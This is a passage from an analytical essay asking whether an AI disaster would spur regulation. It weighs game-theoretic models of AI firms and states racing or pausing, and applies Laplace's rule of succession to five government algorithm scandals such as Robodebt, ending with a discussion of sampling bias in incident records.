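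The model therefore does not settle whether a disaster would lead governments to adopt such measures, which is the central question for the hopeful claim. The scandals bear on this question and are not encouraging. Robodebt began under pressure to find savings, and Australia left that pressure in place while it reformed much else. However, a government can change the incentives of companies within its borders far more easily than two rival states can change each other's.

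### Models in which waiting reduces the danger

Two later models drop the assumption that one side's restraint achieves nothing, and in them fear of disaster can stop a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the leading firm pauses, safety research has time to catch up, which makes both firms safer.

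They compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, a firm that is behind races to catch up, a leader stops once it is far enough ahead of safety research, and firms that are level pause together unless the danger is already too great. Only racing can sustain itself when the risk is low, and only restraint can when the risk is high. At intermediate levels either can, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. A warning shot that raised both firms' estimate of the risk could therefore move them from racing to pausing without any new law, even if they didn't care about anyone else's losses. But restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their internal models can do, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

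Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result for two states choosing between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing for safety removes it. A state that pauses is less likely to win but still can, so pausing gives it a way to reduce the danger. The harm from a catastrophe therefore doesn't cancel out when the state compares racing with pausing.

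Their formulas give definite thresholds. One example is a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states, with fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to win, where the harm from losing control is measured relative to the benefit of winning safely.

| Cost of losing control, relative to the benefit of winning | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Both pause if each trusts the other to, and otherwise both race |
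| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

The middle range is wide. A warning shot that left states in that range would make a moratorium possible, but diplomats would still have to build the trust it needs. Roussel and colleagues point to expert statements, polls and new government institutes as signs that the perceived cost is rising. Two of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states are not single rational actors, and that politicians facing an election may favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest.

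*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how rivals respond to warnings from AI companies. A laboratory that publishes proof of a dangerous capability helps others defend themselves, but it also hints that its research is ahead. In the model, a rival may speed up even if it believes the warning, so the laboratories with the most valuable leads stay silent more often. If a laboratory's only reason to publish is to prevent an accident it would suffer too, it will warn voluntarily only when doing so reduces the overall risk. If laboratories are paid to report, their warnings may no longer reduce that risk.

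Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Public records do not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

The scandals cannot show which of these models is right, because no other government stood to gain if Australia stopped averaging incomes. How much a warning shot could achieve may depend largely on whether a country or company would make the world safer by pausing. A clear leader plausibly could, but one of several close competitors may achieve little by pausing alone.

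### One chance in seven

In none of the five cases did a government bring a new general safeguard into force within five years of exposure. It would be rash to conclude from five cases that the chance is zero. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to avoid that mistake. If every possible success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, then after *k* successes in *n* cases the estimated chance of success in the next one is:

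(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no successes in five cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of reform in the next case of (0 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 1/7, or about 14 per cent. The estimate rises steeply under looser definitions of reform.

| What counts as reform within five years | Successes | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| A new general safeguard in force | 0 of 5 | 1/7, or 14 per cent |
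| Also unenforceable guidance across government | 2 of 5 | 3/7, or 43 per cent |
| Also a programme-specific fix | 3 of 5 | 4/7, or 57 per cent |
| Also stopping the harmful practice | 5 of 5 | 6/7, or 86 per cent |

Two people could therefore look at the same five cases and disagree about whether warning shots usually work or rarely do. A single decision about what to count can matter as much as the definition. The figure in the top row would also rise to 43 per cent if the GDPR's older limits on automated decisions counted as a success for the Dutch affair and the exam scandal.

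The figure of one in seven is also very imprecise. Under the same assumptions, there is a 5 per cent chance that the true rate is above 39 per cent. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real cases, and since there were no real successes, the 14 per cent comes entirely from the imaginary one. Even a precise figure would describe the next scandal over government software, which might be a poor guide to the next frontier AI disaster for the reasons above.

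### The failures and reforms that nobody sees

These five cases are famous partly because officials resisted for years, which gave journalists, courts and inquiries something to uncover. If a government had fixed a similar fault quickly and quietly, the case would probably not be in this sample. Redden and colleagues found 61 cancelled systems, and about half were cancelled before they reached regular use. The sample may therefore make governments look slower to act than they usually are.

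Other failures never become public. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that the AI Incident Database has too few minor events and too many high-profile ones because it relies on media reports. A rise in reports could mean that systems have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or only that journalists are paying more attention.

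Abraham and colleagues checked the problem with self-driving cars, because companies testing them in California must report every collision. The database held 75 incidents from more than ten years, and reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event. They concluded that statistical models built on such data could not establish the level of risk without expert judgement. Benefits agencies in the five scandals had no comparable duty to report each wrongful automated decision, so nobody knows how many smaller failures like Robodebt went unnoticed. If governments did nothing about those failures, counting them would make reform look rarer.

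Whether people call an event a warning shot may also depend on what it led to. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives the example of soldiers who fire a warning shot at a car approaching a checkpoint. If the car keeps coming and they kill the people inside, the news reports a shooting, not a warning shot. A list of remembered warning shots could therefore leave out many that failed.

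Governments can also adopt broad rules without a scandal, as the EU did with the GDPR's limits. Comparing only countries that had scandals cannot show whether a scandal makes such rules more likely, because there is no record of how often similar countries adopted such rules without a scandal. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out Krueger's view that governments can act without a disaster.

The five cases also affected one another. Britain and the Netherlands had less reason to write new limits because they already had the GDPR's, and Dutch ministers put off a national rule while they waited for the EU. Two of the cases are British and involved the same parliament. If those two are counted as one, there are no successes in four cases, and Laplace's rule gives 1/6. If the Dutch affair is also left out, the rule gives 1/5. With no cases at all, it gives 1/2.
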